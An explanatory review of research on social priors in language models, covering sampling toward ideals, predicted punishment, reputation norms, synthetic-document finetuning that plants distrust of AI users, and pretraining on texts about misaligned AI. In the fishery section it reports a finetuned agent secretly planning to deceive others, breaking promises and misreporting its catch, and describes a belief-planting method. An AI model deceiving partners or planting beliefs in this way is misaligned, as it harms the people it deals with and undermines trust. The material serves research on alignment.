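*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction tuning damages a model's ability to draw random samples, even from a distribution it can describe accurately. GPT-4's samples might therefore differ from the list because the model keeps repeating a few answers. The control condition does not rule this out, because the statistical test that Sivaprasad and colleagues used mainly detects a shift up or down. A model that answered 45 a hundred times would pass it. But repeating a few answers doesn't explain why those answers follow the grades, so at most it affects how to interpret the effect's size.

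### Familiar quantities

The second test used 500 real quantities from ten domains, such as hours of television per day. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a sample for each. After ten failures and 46 ties were excluded, the sample fell on the same side of the average as the ideal for 304 of 444 quantities, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result is highly significant, but almost a third of the samples fell on the other side.

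In one practical case, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated how long patients would take to recover. Its estimates fell below the averages it had stated, toward the recovery times it considered ideal, more often than expected by chance. A hospital that used such estimates to plan its capacity would run short of beds.

These norms must come from training, since the prompt supplies neither number, but it is less clear which stage of training they come from. In their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), Sivaprasad and colleagues report that the pull towards the ideal grows with model size and with instruction tuning. If tuning strengthens the pull, some of it probably existed before tuning, but they acknowledge that their study separates the effects of pretraining and tuning only coarsely.

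The familiar concepts also lack the control that made the glubbing experiment convincing, because nobody can remove a model's existing opinion of television. Other habits can then look like a preference for the ideal, as one of the paper's smaller experiments shows. GPT-4 answered the questions from the human study, and 28 of its 36 mean samples fell between 2 and 5, whatever the question was about. For calories eaten in a day, its average was 2,400, its ideal was 2,000 and its sample was 3.7. For the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, the figures were 67.3, 0 and 3.35. Both samples count as shifts towards the ideal, but the calorie sample is absurd, and the cheating sample probably has the same cause. Many of the questions concerned bad behaviour, for which GPT-4's ideal was zero, so any tendency to write small numbers would appear to support the theory.

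The paper uses the same data to argue that the model's ideals differ from people's, because GPT-4's normalized scores had a correlation of −0.02 with people's. But the samples don't depend on the question, so they can't support that conclusion. The stated ideals are better evidence. On average, people gave 13.71% as the ideal share of high school students who drink underage, while GPT-4 gave zero. But a few high answers can raise the human average above zero, so the typical person may agree with GPT-4.

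Ratings of typical examples avoid the problem with small numbers. GPT-4 read short descriptions of teachers, grandmothers, cars and so on, and rated how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was. On this measure, typical examples were better than average ones. High-school teachers scored 2.75 for averageness, 3.66 for idealness and 3.86 as examples. A grandmother who goes to casinos and rock concerts got a relatively low rating as an example of a grandmother. However, one of the three questions behind the example score uses the phrase "good example", which invites a judgement of quality. Still, if an employer asked a model whether someone was a typical candidate, the model could rate an unconventional candidate lower in the same way.

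### Predicting disapproval and punishment

Norms also include expectations about what happens to people who break them. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, compared these expectations in models and people. Their dataset, NormReact, contains 450 everyday violations drawn from Reddit, such as a man wearing his friend's and his brother's underwear. Each of the 871 human raters judged three scenarios. They chose the emotions that the violator and observers would feel, then what the observers would do and should do. The observers were close (family and good friends), more distant (coworkers and acquaintances) or strangers. Observers could do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, or praise or celebrate the act.

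Six models received the same questions with no role prompt: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, and the smaller open models GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B.

People expected less action from observers who were less close to the violator. The share of "do nothing" answers was 22% for close observers, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers, while direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% and then to 8%. But anger, contempt and disgust made up a larger share of the reactions people expected from strangers (65%) than from close observers (47%).

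The models predicted harsher responses than people's. Open models overpredicted anger among observers by up to 27% and disgust by up to 16%, while proprietary models overpredicted contempt from acquaintances and strangers by up to 18%. The largest gap was in gossip, which the open models overpredicted by up to 66% for acquaintances. These figures are presumably percentage points, since Rai and colleagues describe gossip as becoming the dominant response. The proprietary models and GPT-OSS did shift towards predicting inaction for strangers, but not enough to match people.

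All six models also left out most of the shame and guilt that observers can feel on someone else's behalf. These made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected of close observers and 9% of those they expected of strangers. The models' shares were 4% to 11% for close observers and almost zero for other observers. A mother who feels ashamed of her son may try to repair the damage, and a model that predicts only anger will miss this response.

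To measure accuracy, the researchers reduced the behaviour question to whether an observer would punish the violator at all. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of predicted punishments that are correct with the share of expected punishments that the model predicts, and has a maximum of 1. The paper gives a mean of 0.8 for close observers, 0.7 for acquaintances and 0.48 for strangers. Another passage gives 0.69 and 0.56 for the first two, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but accuracy falls with distance in both versions. Part of the fall may occur because F1 tends to drop when the event becomes rarer, and people expect strangers to punish in fewer than half of cases.

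The models also made different kinds of errors. When Claude predicted a reaction from strangers, it was right 80% of the time, and it found 73% of the reactions that people expected. Llama 4 Scout found 96% of them but was right only 69% of the time. A moderation tool built on Llama would raise more false alarms than one built on Claude but miss fewer real complaints.

The open models may expect more punishment because they overestimated how wrong the acts were. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated wrongness much as people did, and Claude rated the acts as less wrong. These three models' errors are therefore in predicting how people respond to a wrong, which requires different social knowledge from judging how wrong an act is.

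The pull towards an ideal might explain part of the models' harshness. When asked what observers should do, rather than what they would do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both cases. If a model's view of what observers should do affects its predictions, it will predict too much confrontation. This doesn't explain the gossip, which the models predicted far too often but did not recommend.

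A better explanation for the excess gossip may be that the models' answers varied too little. Every model's answers were significantly more concentrated than the human answers. Suppose a model assigns gossip a probability of 40% in most scenarios, more than any other response. If it always gives the most likely response, gossip will make up nearly all its answers, and they will differ greatly from human answers even though its estimate was reasonable. This explanation works less well for strangers. The most common human answer there was to do nothing, so a model with accurate estimates that always gave the most likely response would predict inaction too often. Asking the models for the percentage of observers who would gossip, confront or do nothing would help to distinguish wrong estimates from answers that vary too little.

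The human answers are predictions too, and nobody observed what the neighbours and coworkers did. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how strongly others enforce norms. If the raters did so here, the models exaggerate that overestimate, and their predictions are further from real behaviour than the study suggests.

Rai and colleagues suggest three causes: the training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, post-training rewards decisive answers, and safety policies encourage open condemnation. The first seems very plausible for scenarios from Reddit, since people who aren't bothered by a friend's behaviour seldom write about it. But the researchers tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't tell which stage of training is responsible. They also used a single prompt wording and covered only American norms. They expect the results to hold under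 other wordings because the errors vary so regularly with social distance. That regularity is encouraging, but testing a few other wordings would have settled the question.

### Four rules for judging a refusal

Whether a punishment is fair can depend on who receives it. Theories of cooperation describe this with reputation norms, which are rules that label a donor good or bad based on what the donor did and the reputation of the person who needed help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) worked out which norms 21 models follow. The table lists four well-known norms and the label each gives the donor. The last column shows the share of interactions in which people would end up helping, according to a mathematical model described below.

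| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Suppose Ana refuses to lend money to Ben, who has a bad reputation. Image scoring labels Ana bad because she refused, regardless of Ben's reputation. Simple standing labels her good because Ben's reputation justifies the refusal, but it would also have labelled her good if she had lent him the money. Stern judging labels her good for refusing and would have labelled her bad for lending. Shunning labels her bad whether she lends or refuses, because Ben has a bad reputation.

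Pires and colleagues wrote 43,200 prompts describing such encounters, 10,800 for each of the four situations in the table. Each prompt included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient and whether the donor had helped, and the model had to give a new one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". The prompts varied in wording, the kind of help, and the gender and cultural origin of the names. The researchers defined a model's norm by its share of "good" answers in each situation. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, so a share of 0.5 means that the answer depended on the details of the prompt. It does not measure the model's confidence in any one case.

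Almost all the models judged it good to help recipients with good reputations and bad to refuse them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, an old, small model that largely ignored the recipient's reputation. The models disagreed about recipients with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged a refusal, which places these models between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients.

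In most families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, so they took more account of whom the donor had refused, but there were large exceptions. Llama 2 13B mixed the same two norms as most models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed quite different norms. Within the same generation, Gemma 2 moved towards shunning between its 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed near image scoring and hardly varied with the wording, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a very different norm. Anthropic has similar ethical aims for both, so a developer's stated values don't determine which norm its models follow. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and the norms changed so much between versions that we can't assume current models share them.

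Judgements varied more when the prompt stated only "Liam needs help" than when it specified that someone needed money to eat. Nearly all the models also judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and apparent origin of the names, so stereotypes like those that word lists detect may affect these judgements too.

### What the rules would do to cooperation

The predictions in the table come from a model of a population, with no language model playing. A hundred agents meet in pairs. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost to give the other a benefit, which is five times as large in the main calculation. Each agent has one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only people with a good reputation. Everyone else then labels the donor by the same norm, with occasional mistakes. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. One agent copies another with probability

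1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other agent's strategy earns and β sets how much earnings matter. If both earn the same, the probability is one half. Agents also switch strategy at random now and then. The cooperation figure is the long-run share of encounters in which the donor helps.

Suppose Ana helps only people with a good reputation. Under image scoring, she damages her own reputation each time she refuses someone like Ben, and the next person may then refuse her. Shunning is worse, because everyone who meets Ben gets a bad reputation, and bad reputations spread through the population. Under stern judging, Ana keeps her good reputation when she refuses, and anyone who keeps helping people like Ben gets a bad one. Simple standing also lets her refuse without harming her reputation, but people who help everyone keep a good reputation too, and their help lets freeloaders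 survive.

On this measure, Llama 3.3 70B's norm would produce the most cooperation, and most of the other models' norms would score between 0.5 and 0.75. But small departures from simple standing can have a large effect on cooperation. Although GPT-4o's judgements about bad recipients were close to simple standing, it sometimes approved of refusing a good person, and its norm was predicted to produce little cooperation.

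All of this assumes that everyone agrees on who is good. When agents keep private opinions, the ranking changes completely. If you think well of Ben and your neighbour doesn't, then under stern judging Ana's refusal to help him makes you think she is bad and your neighbour think she is good, so one disagreement leads to another. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm falls almost to zero in this setting. Image scoring ignores Ben's reputation, so such disagreements can't spread, and cooperation stays moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm.

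These figures are best read as a comparison of norms. The calculation assumes that everyone consults the same language model about every encounter and fully adopts its opinion, which no real community does. It also doesn't show how the language models would behave as players in repeated games. But the finding about private opinions is still useful, because it means that the best norm to train into a model depends on whether people share their information.

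### Prompts that move the judgement

Pires and colleagues then added four kinds of instruction to the prompts. For universalisation, they told the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as it did. For empathising, they told it to imagine itself as the donor. For signalling, they asked it whether its label would reward cooperation and discourage refusals. For motivation, they told it that its label could affect other people's choices and that its goal was to maximize cooperation.

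The two instructions with a clear goal had consistent effects. Signalling made every model shown less likely to approve of a refusal, and motivation moved them all towards image scoring. The effects of the other two depended on the model. The instruction to imagine being the donor moved Phi-4 towards simple standing, making it more forgiving of a refusal, but moved Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning. Universalisation moved Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B towards image scoring and Gemini 1.5 Pro towards shunning. It led Llama 3.1 8B to call every donor bad, including those who had helped good people.

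Apart from such extremes, most of these changes shift the models' norms without overriding them. Pires and colleagues note that the models stayed within the same general region of norms. Gemini and Llama moved a lot, while Qwen hardly moved.

The motivation prompt also shows that a model can accept a goal and choose a poor way to reach it. When reputations are public, image scoring produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. A model that starts near simple standing and moves towards image scoring to maximize cooperation will therefore reduce it, according to the population model. The move makes sense if opinions are private, but the prompt did not specify whether they were. More likely, the models simply associated cooperating with good and refusing with bad.

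### Learning the rules of a new group

These instructions told the models what to aim for, but a newcomer to a group often has to work out its norms from what members do and how they react to mistakes. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this with norms they are unlikely to have seen in training.

The newcomer in their experiment was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, which had to answer difficult exam questions. It could improve its answers by debating with two GPT-5 nano agents, but those agents followed one of 48 hidden rules, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble" or writing more than 400 words. If the newcomer broke the rule, the agents replied only "No response." In some rounds, the newcomer could watch them debate without taking part.

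Given only a record of the last ten debates, the newcomer rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 0.3. Using a frontier model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added components that edited the newcomer's message before it was sent. The simplest rewrote the message to resemble those of the other agents. Another first wrote down what the rule seemed to be and then applied it. A third tracked what each agent appeared to believe about the rule, and a fourth compared accepted messages with rejected ones. These components helped considerably, but how much depended on the type of rule and the model that ran them.

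Wynn and colleagues' conclusion that models need a separate mechanism for learning norms may be too strong. The added components also signaled to the newcomer that the group had norms and that they mattered, and this hint might account for much of the improvement. A useful control would give the memory-only newcomer one extra sentence saying that the group enforces a hidden rule.

GPT-4 did learn an invented norm from a single prompt in the glubbing experiment, but that prompt put a grade next to every number, so the relevant feature was already clear. The newcomer had to find the relevant feature among everything the other agents wrote, with silence as the only sign of a mistake.

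Another experiment tested whether models can tell an enforced rule from a habit. The group enforced the use of one symbol, but its members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which nobody required. According to one component's description of the norm, the newcomer should include all four. In general, the better a model followed the rule, the more of the habits it copied, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The components that took rejected messages into account did somewhat better.

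Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside and the newcomer can't tell which habit gets a reply. Children also imitate unnecessary actions, but according to Wynn and colleagues they do so because they take the actions to be norms, and they do it less when it has a downside. The models kept copying even when the researchers penalized it. This is a weakness in learning a group's norms from context, and it would be easy to miss in an experiment that checked only whether the newcomer followed the rule.

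## Planting a prior with documents about AI users

The experiments so far measured priors that models already had, so researchers could only infer which training text had produced them. Kumar and colleagues instead generated documents about people who use AI assistants, trained copies of one model on them, and tested whether the copies treated people differently afterwards.

### Four accounts of the same users

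Their method, synthetic-document finetuning, plants a belief by imitating pretraining. A language model writes thousands of articles, papers and forum threads that all assume a chosen claim, and the researchers train the target model to predict this text. The claim ends up in the weights, so it doesn't depend on the prompt, and it seems to hold up better in conversation than a claim made in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used documents to train a model to believe whatever facts its system prompt listed. This worked better than a prompt alone, but when a user kept pushing back, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs planted by ordinary synthetic-document finetuning.

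Kumar and colleagues drew 1,625 scenarios from public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use AI. Each scenario combines a field, a role and a task, such as a product manager drafting a strategy document. Google's Gemma 4 31B wrote outlines with a gap for the person's motive, then turned each into four documents, one for each type of motive. Prosocial users want to help others, self-advancing users pursue their own legitimate goals, and task-instrumental users just want to get the task done. Antisocial users seek an advantage over others through deception, coercion or breaking rules.

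In one set of newspaper articles, the prosocial product manager wants to make the product usable for people with severe motor impairments. The antisocial one misrepresents the project to get a bigger budget and leaves the engineers with impossible deadlines. Each article also reports, as an established finding, that most people use AI for the same kind of motive, prosocial or antisocial, as the manager it describes.

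Each corpus had 12,358 training documents, about 11 million words. For each corpus, the researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model that was already instruction-tuned, each with a different random seed. They then repeated the experiments on another instruction-tuned model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

The best part of the design is that the prosocial and antisocial corpora share the same topics, genres and names, so these can't explain any difference in how the models behave. But the documents are far more insistent than ordinary text. Gemma had instructions to make the finding "unmistakable", and it revised every draft to strengthen it. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), consistency between documents and direct reinforcement of the claim matter more for planting a belief than how realistic the documents look. The four corpora are therefore close to ideal for planting a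 belief, whereas real accounts of AI users contradict each other.

### What the trained models believed

The original Qwen model endorsed antisocial descriptions of AI users in 6.7% of its answers, and the antisocial models did so in 97.8%. These were forced choices, which can make a belief look more certain than it is. When the researchers had the models divide 100 points among the four motives and "no single main purpose", the original model gave 4.6 to the antisocial motive and the antisocial models gave it 67.9. The differences between the models remained when the researchers told them in a system message that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer with what they really believed.

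The shift also spread to people the documents never described. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, antisocial training lowered trust in AI users from 3.67 to 1.00 and trust in people generally from 4.00 to 1.67. The antisocial models also rated the world as less good and less safe than the original model did.

A model could have learned which answers to give without representing them as true, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at its activations. They gave the original Qwen true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and found a direction in its activations that separated the true statements from the false ones. They then measured where the claims about AI users fell along this direction in the trained models. In each model, claims from its own corpus fell closer to the "true" end than claims from the other three corpora. Negated versions of those claims fell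 farther from that end, so the direction was not just detecting familiar words.

Only the order of the claims is informative, because all four sets also moved towards "true" in two control models trained without documents about AI users. The probe was also less reliable in OLMo. It ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time in the original model but only 70% to 84% of the time in the trained ones, although the models' own claims still usually came first. The probe supports the view that the models learned a belief as well as a way of answering, but it doesn't show that they use this belief when they decide how to treat someone.

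### The trust game

To test decisions, Kumar and colleagues used the trust game, with the model as the sender and $10 to start with. If the model sends s dollars, which the experimenter triples, and the partner returns r, the final amounts are

model: 10 − s + r

partner: 3s − r.

For example, if the model sends $4, the partner receives $12. If the partner returns $5, the model ends with $11 and the partner with $7.

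If the model sends s dollars and the partner returns a share p of the tripled money, the model ends with 10 + (3p − 1)s dollars, so it gains from sending only when p is above one third. A player that cared only about average winnings would send all $10 if it expected more than $10 back, and otherwise send nothing.

The models did not play this way. In a separate prompt, the original Qwen predicted that an unfamiliar person would return $11.30 if it sent everything, a small profit, but it sent only $1.54. The antisocial models predicted a return of $9.73, a small loss, and sent $3.47. The prosocial models sent more than the antisocial ones, as expected from the planted beliefs, but both sent more than the original.

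It isn't clear why finetuning on antisocial documents would make a model send more money than it did before. Finetuning doesn't always have this effect, since a control model finetuned on stories about good luck sent about as much as the original. The comparison between the prosocial and antisocial models is more reliable because both had similar training, but the antisocial transfers varied a lot between seeds (the standard error was $1.22).

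As expected, OLMo's prosocial models sent a stranger the most ($3.4), followed by the original ($2.3) and the antisocial models ($1.1). But the antisocial models predicted they would get slightly more back than the prosocial ones did ($13.2 against $12.6). So in both models, the predicted return is a poor guide to the amount sent.

### When the partner has a record

In other rounds, the prompt showed how the partner had treated earlier players. When it showed three exchanges in which the partner had returned little, both the prosocial and the antisocial Qwen models sent nothing. When it showed ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial models sent $4.3.

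| Partner, with a record of ten exchanges | Original Qwen | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $6.21 | about $8.6 | $7.26 |
| AI user, generous record | $5.99 | about $8.6 | $3.66 |
| Person, exploitative record | $3.93 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, generous record | $5.13 | $8.9 | $8.98 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $3.64 | $5.4 | $7.19 |

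The prosocial models sent more after ten bad exchanges than after three, which is odd because more evidence of exploitation should lower a model's estimate of what it will get back. At least part of this response was there before the finetuning, since the original Qwen sent $3.93 to a person with ten bad exchanges, more than twice what it sent to a stranger with no record. A long record may work like a set of demonstrations, with the model copying the many players it sees sending money.

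A record of generous exchanges did not fully override the prior. It seems to have corrected the antisocial models' predictions about AI users, but not how they treated them. After ten generous exchanges, these models sent a person $7.26 but an AI user only $3.66. Yet they and the prosocial models expected about the same amount back from the AI user, roughly $15 for the full $10.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the distrust is directed at people. Here a random device decided how much to return. Its record matched the person's, and any money it didn't return went to another participant. The antisocial models sent $7.19 to the device with the exploitative record and $0.08 to the person. A general reluctance to part with money would have lowered both amounts.

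However, sending $7.19 to a device that has returned very little is a bad bet, so these models were not just estimating the odds and then trusting people less. They might have refused to reward someone who had exploited others, which is a different motive from distrust. The OLMo results are also weaker. Like antisocial Qwen, antisocial OLMo sent more to the device ($3.5) than to the person ($1.5). But prosocial OLMo sent the device even more ($6.5), whereas in Qwen the prosocial models sent it less than the antisocial ones.

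### Suspicion of ordinary requests

Kumar and colleagues also tested the models on requests for help, which are closer to ordinary use than a trust game. The models judged the user's intent in 300 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous ("dual-use") and a malicious version. The antisocial models judged the intent negative in 78% of the benign requests and 99% of the dual-use ones, compared with at most 2% and 23% for the other models.

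The researchers then added five earlier requests from the same fictional user. In one pair of histories, a college instructor asks for a lesson outline, either to help students with different levels of preparation (the prosocial history) or to give one class an edge over the others by teaching "testable shortcuts" (the exploitative history). Compared with the prosocial histories, the exploitative ones raised the rate of negative judgements on dual-use requests by 26 to 29 percentage points in three of the four trained groups. They made no difference in the fourth group, the antisocial models.

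These models were already near 100%, so a bad history could hardly have raised their rate, but a good history had plenty of room to lower it and didn't. When the models judged a history by itself, the antisocial ones saw negative intent 85% to 95% of the time, whether the history was good or bad. They seem to have interpreted the evidence in line with the prior, so the evidence could do little to correct it. The original Qwen also revised its judgements by only 9 points, less than the other trained models did, so the default used for comparison was not especially responsive to evidence either.

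The antisocial models were more helpful with malicious requests than the original model was, although a suspicious model might be expected to refuse them. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help), they scored 0.27 on these requests, compared with 0.03 for the original. They were slightly less helpful on benign requests (0.79 against 0.87).

This is hard to explain by a change in beliefs about users alone, because the antisocial documents also changed how the models described themselves and behaved. The models' average alignment rating on a set of open-ended questions fell from 84 to 23 out of 100, and on a personality test they chose the Machiavellian answer 96% of the time, up from 22%. A model that has become more exploitative may help malicious users for that reason, whatever it believes about them. When Kumar and colleagues limited how far the models drifted along the Assistant Axis,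 a measure of distance from the default assistant persona, the planted beliefs and the gap in transfers persisted. This is evidence against drift along that axis as the explanation, but the models may have become more exploitative in other ways.

### One antisocial agent in a fishery

The next experiment tested whether a planted prior could affect a whole group. In the fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. To keep the lake full, the group must leave at least 50 tons, so each agent can take up to 10 tons. If the stock falls to S tons, the sustainable share falls to S/10.

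The table shows how many groups still had fish to catch in month 12.

| Group | Qwen groups reaching month 12 | Average months for Qwen | OLMo groups reaching month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 7 of 15 |
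| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 0 of 15 |

One antisocial Qwen agent was enough to ruin every group. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. In all 15 runs, its private notes for that month contained a plan to mislead the others. It later broke 82% of its promises to limit how much it took.

In one run, the antisocial agent, Luke, takes 25 tons in the first month. When the others object, he proposes a limit of 15 tons each, and they agree. He then tries to take 25 tons again and gets 24. He calls this a miscalculation, although he wrote in his private notes that he meant to exceed the limit unnoticed. The lake is now empty. Luke is only partly to blame, because the agreed limit was itself unsustainable. Only 70 tons were left at the start of the second month, so the sustainable share was 7 tons each. The original agents could keep a full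 lake full, but in this run they couldn't work out a safe catch once someone had depleted it.

Luke's reasoning is some evidence that beliefs about others cause the overfishing. He expects the other fishermen to deceive and coerce him too, and decides to take more than they do. But some of his notes closely follow the training documents. He describes everyone's main goal as "an unfair edge", a phrase that also appears in an antisocial newspaper article. In a group of five antisocial agents, the discussion ends with two identical messages, unrelated to fishing, about a user who wants a summary of some findings. The agents may therefore have sometimes continued their training documents instead of applying a belief about people to a new situation.

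Finetuning also made some models reply in the wrong format, so the researchers gave every Qwen model in the fishery, including the original, brief extra training to fix this. Even then, groups of five prosocial agents usually failed, which suggests that finetuning had damaged something other than trust. The comparison between one prosocial and one antisocial agent is more convincing, and OLMo supports it, with 7 groups against 0. OLMo doesn't support the comparison between groups of five trained agents, because all of those groups collapsed.

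### Tone, misbehaving AI and dose

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gloomy tone of the antisocial documents alone could change a model. They trained one model on stories of misfortune, such as a frost that destroys an orchard, and another on stories of good luck, such as a warm spring that fills an orchard with fruit. No person caused any of the events. Neither model adopted the claims about AI users or became suspicious of benign requests.

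The misfortune model sent less money than the original, even in the dictator game, where the partner can't return anything. Tone can therefore affect generosity. Neither control gave usable results in the fishery, so tone remains a possible influence there. Each model was trained only once.

Another explanation is that the documents changed the model's idea of itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues had already found in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that text about how AI systems behave can affect a model's behavior. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen on some of that paper's documents, which describe misaligned AI. The resulting models endorsed the antisocial view of users only 7.8% of the time. In the fishery, 5 of 15 groups with one such agent reached month 12. These agents never wrote a plan to mislead the others, and they described their own catch as cooperative in 101 of 102 private decisions.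 However, in 11 of the 15 runs they took more than the sustainable share in the first month.

So the two kinds of text have different effects. But the antisocial documents lowered the models' alignment rating to 23, while the misaligned-AI documents left it almost unchanged at 85. A fairer control would be a corpus that made the models as misaligned as the antisocial documents did, without describing users.

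The researchers also rewrote the antisocial documents to leave out descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Models trained on the new version still endorsed the antisocial claims, and one of them was still enough to ruin every fishery group. But in the dictator game they gave a person $9.39, compared with $3.02 from the first set of antisocial models and nothing from the original model. The change appears to have affected the models' generosity much more than their belief about users. However, the rewritten documents still contained some descriptions of AI behavior, including a sentence that calls the AI system "optimized" for a world of manipulation.

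In the last control, antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training tokens, and ordinary web text made up the rest. There were about 130 of these documents, and the model saw each one roughly three times. Endorsement reached 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after web text alone.

Kumar and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which reports on how people use AI become training data and shape how the next models treat people. The dose result makes this more plausible, but 130 documents that all repeat the same finding are not much like 1% of the internet. Behaviour also tracked the dose less closely than belief did. Models trained on 1% antisocial documents sent a stranger $4.38, and those trained only on such documents sent $3.51, a small difference for a hundredfold increase in the share of antisocial documents.

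### Changing the text in pretraining

All these documents were added after instruction tuning, and a model might learn something different from the same text in pretraining. Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text, but their documents described AI systems, not users. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

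The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to those of the current system. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect generalizes. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned answer.

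| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect that carried over to the new questions, while the misaligned documents had a much smaller effect that did not carry over. A model guessing between the two answers would choose the misaligned one half the time, so 51% doesn't show that the model had learned to prefer misbehaviour. It may only have lost a slight preference for the aligned answer. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. However, Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

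They then gave all four models the same instruction tuning. With a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. A prior from pretraining can therefore survive tuning, at least the fairly light tuning used here. But the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

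This matters for the antisocial models because developers normally tune a model after it has read such documents. If descriptions of bad users work like descriptions of bad AI, tuning might remove much of the suspicion or even reverse it. The timing of the documents could change this. Tice and colleagues found larger effects in base models when they added the documents near the end of pretraining, and some of the misaligned documents added late left models more misaligned after tuning. Kumar and colleagues added theirs later still, with no further assistant training except the short repair for the fishery. Their results are good evidence that text about users can change how a model treats people, but the same text may have a considerably smaller effect in ordinary pretraining.

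## Examples that contradict what the model already believes

Kumar and colleagues changed what a model expected of people by training it further, but most users can only change the prompt. The simplest way to test whether a prompt can override what a model learned in training is to fill the prompt with examples that are all mislabeled in the same way. For example, every enthusiastic film review is labeled "negative" and every hostile one "positive", and the model then has to label a new review.

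A test that contradicts the usual meaning of "negative" makes an override easy to recognize, because the demonstrations and the prior lead to opposite answers. But that meaning is hardly a social prior. Labels for hate speech, emotions and moral judgements are closer to social priors, and tests on them have given less clear results.

### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), researchers at Google ran this test on six classification tasks, including film reviews, financial sentiment and hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations of each label, and the researchers flipped a growing share of these labels, from none to all. Flipping half makes the labels random, so the model can learn nothing from them, but when all are flipped they follow a consistent rule, which is to give the opposite of the usual answer.

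The researchers scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations gets a low score. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly after ordinary demonstrations. If it follows the flipped ones perfectly, it reverses every answer, so the 80 correct answers become wrong, the 20 wrong ones become right, and its accuracy falls to 20%. A score that stays near 80% means the model ignored the demonstrations, a score near 50% is what a coin toss would give, and only a score clearly below 50% shows that the demonstrations overrode what the model already believed.

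OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with no labels flipped and 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so its actual drop was about 84% of the full drop. Small models stayed close to their starting scores and often remained above 50% even with every label flipped. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%.

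The paper concludes that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, which is surprising, since larger models presumably have stronger priors. The three versions of Google's PaLM, which differ only in size, are better evidence about scale than OpenAI's models. The researchers count the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like one, although it has almost three times as many parameters as the middle version of PaLM. OpenAI also never disclosed the size of text-davinci-002.

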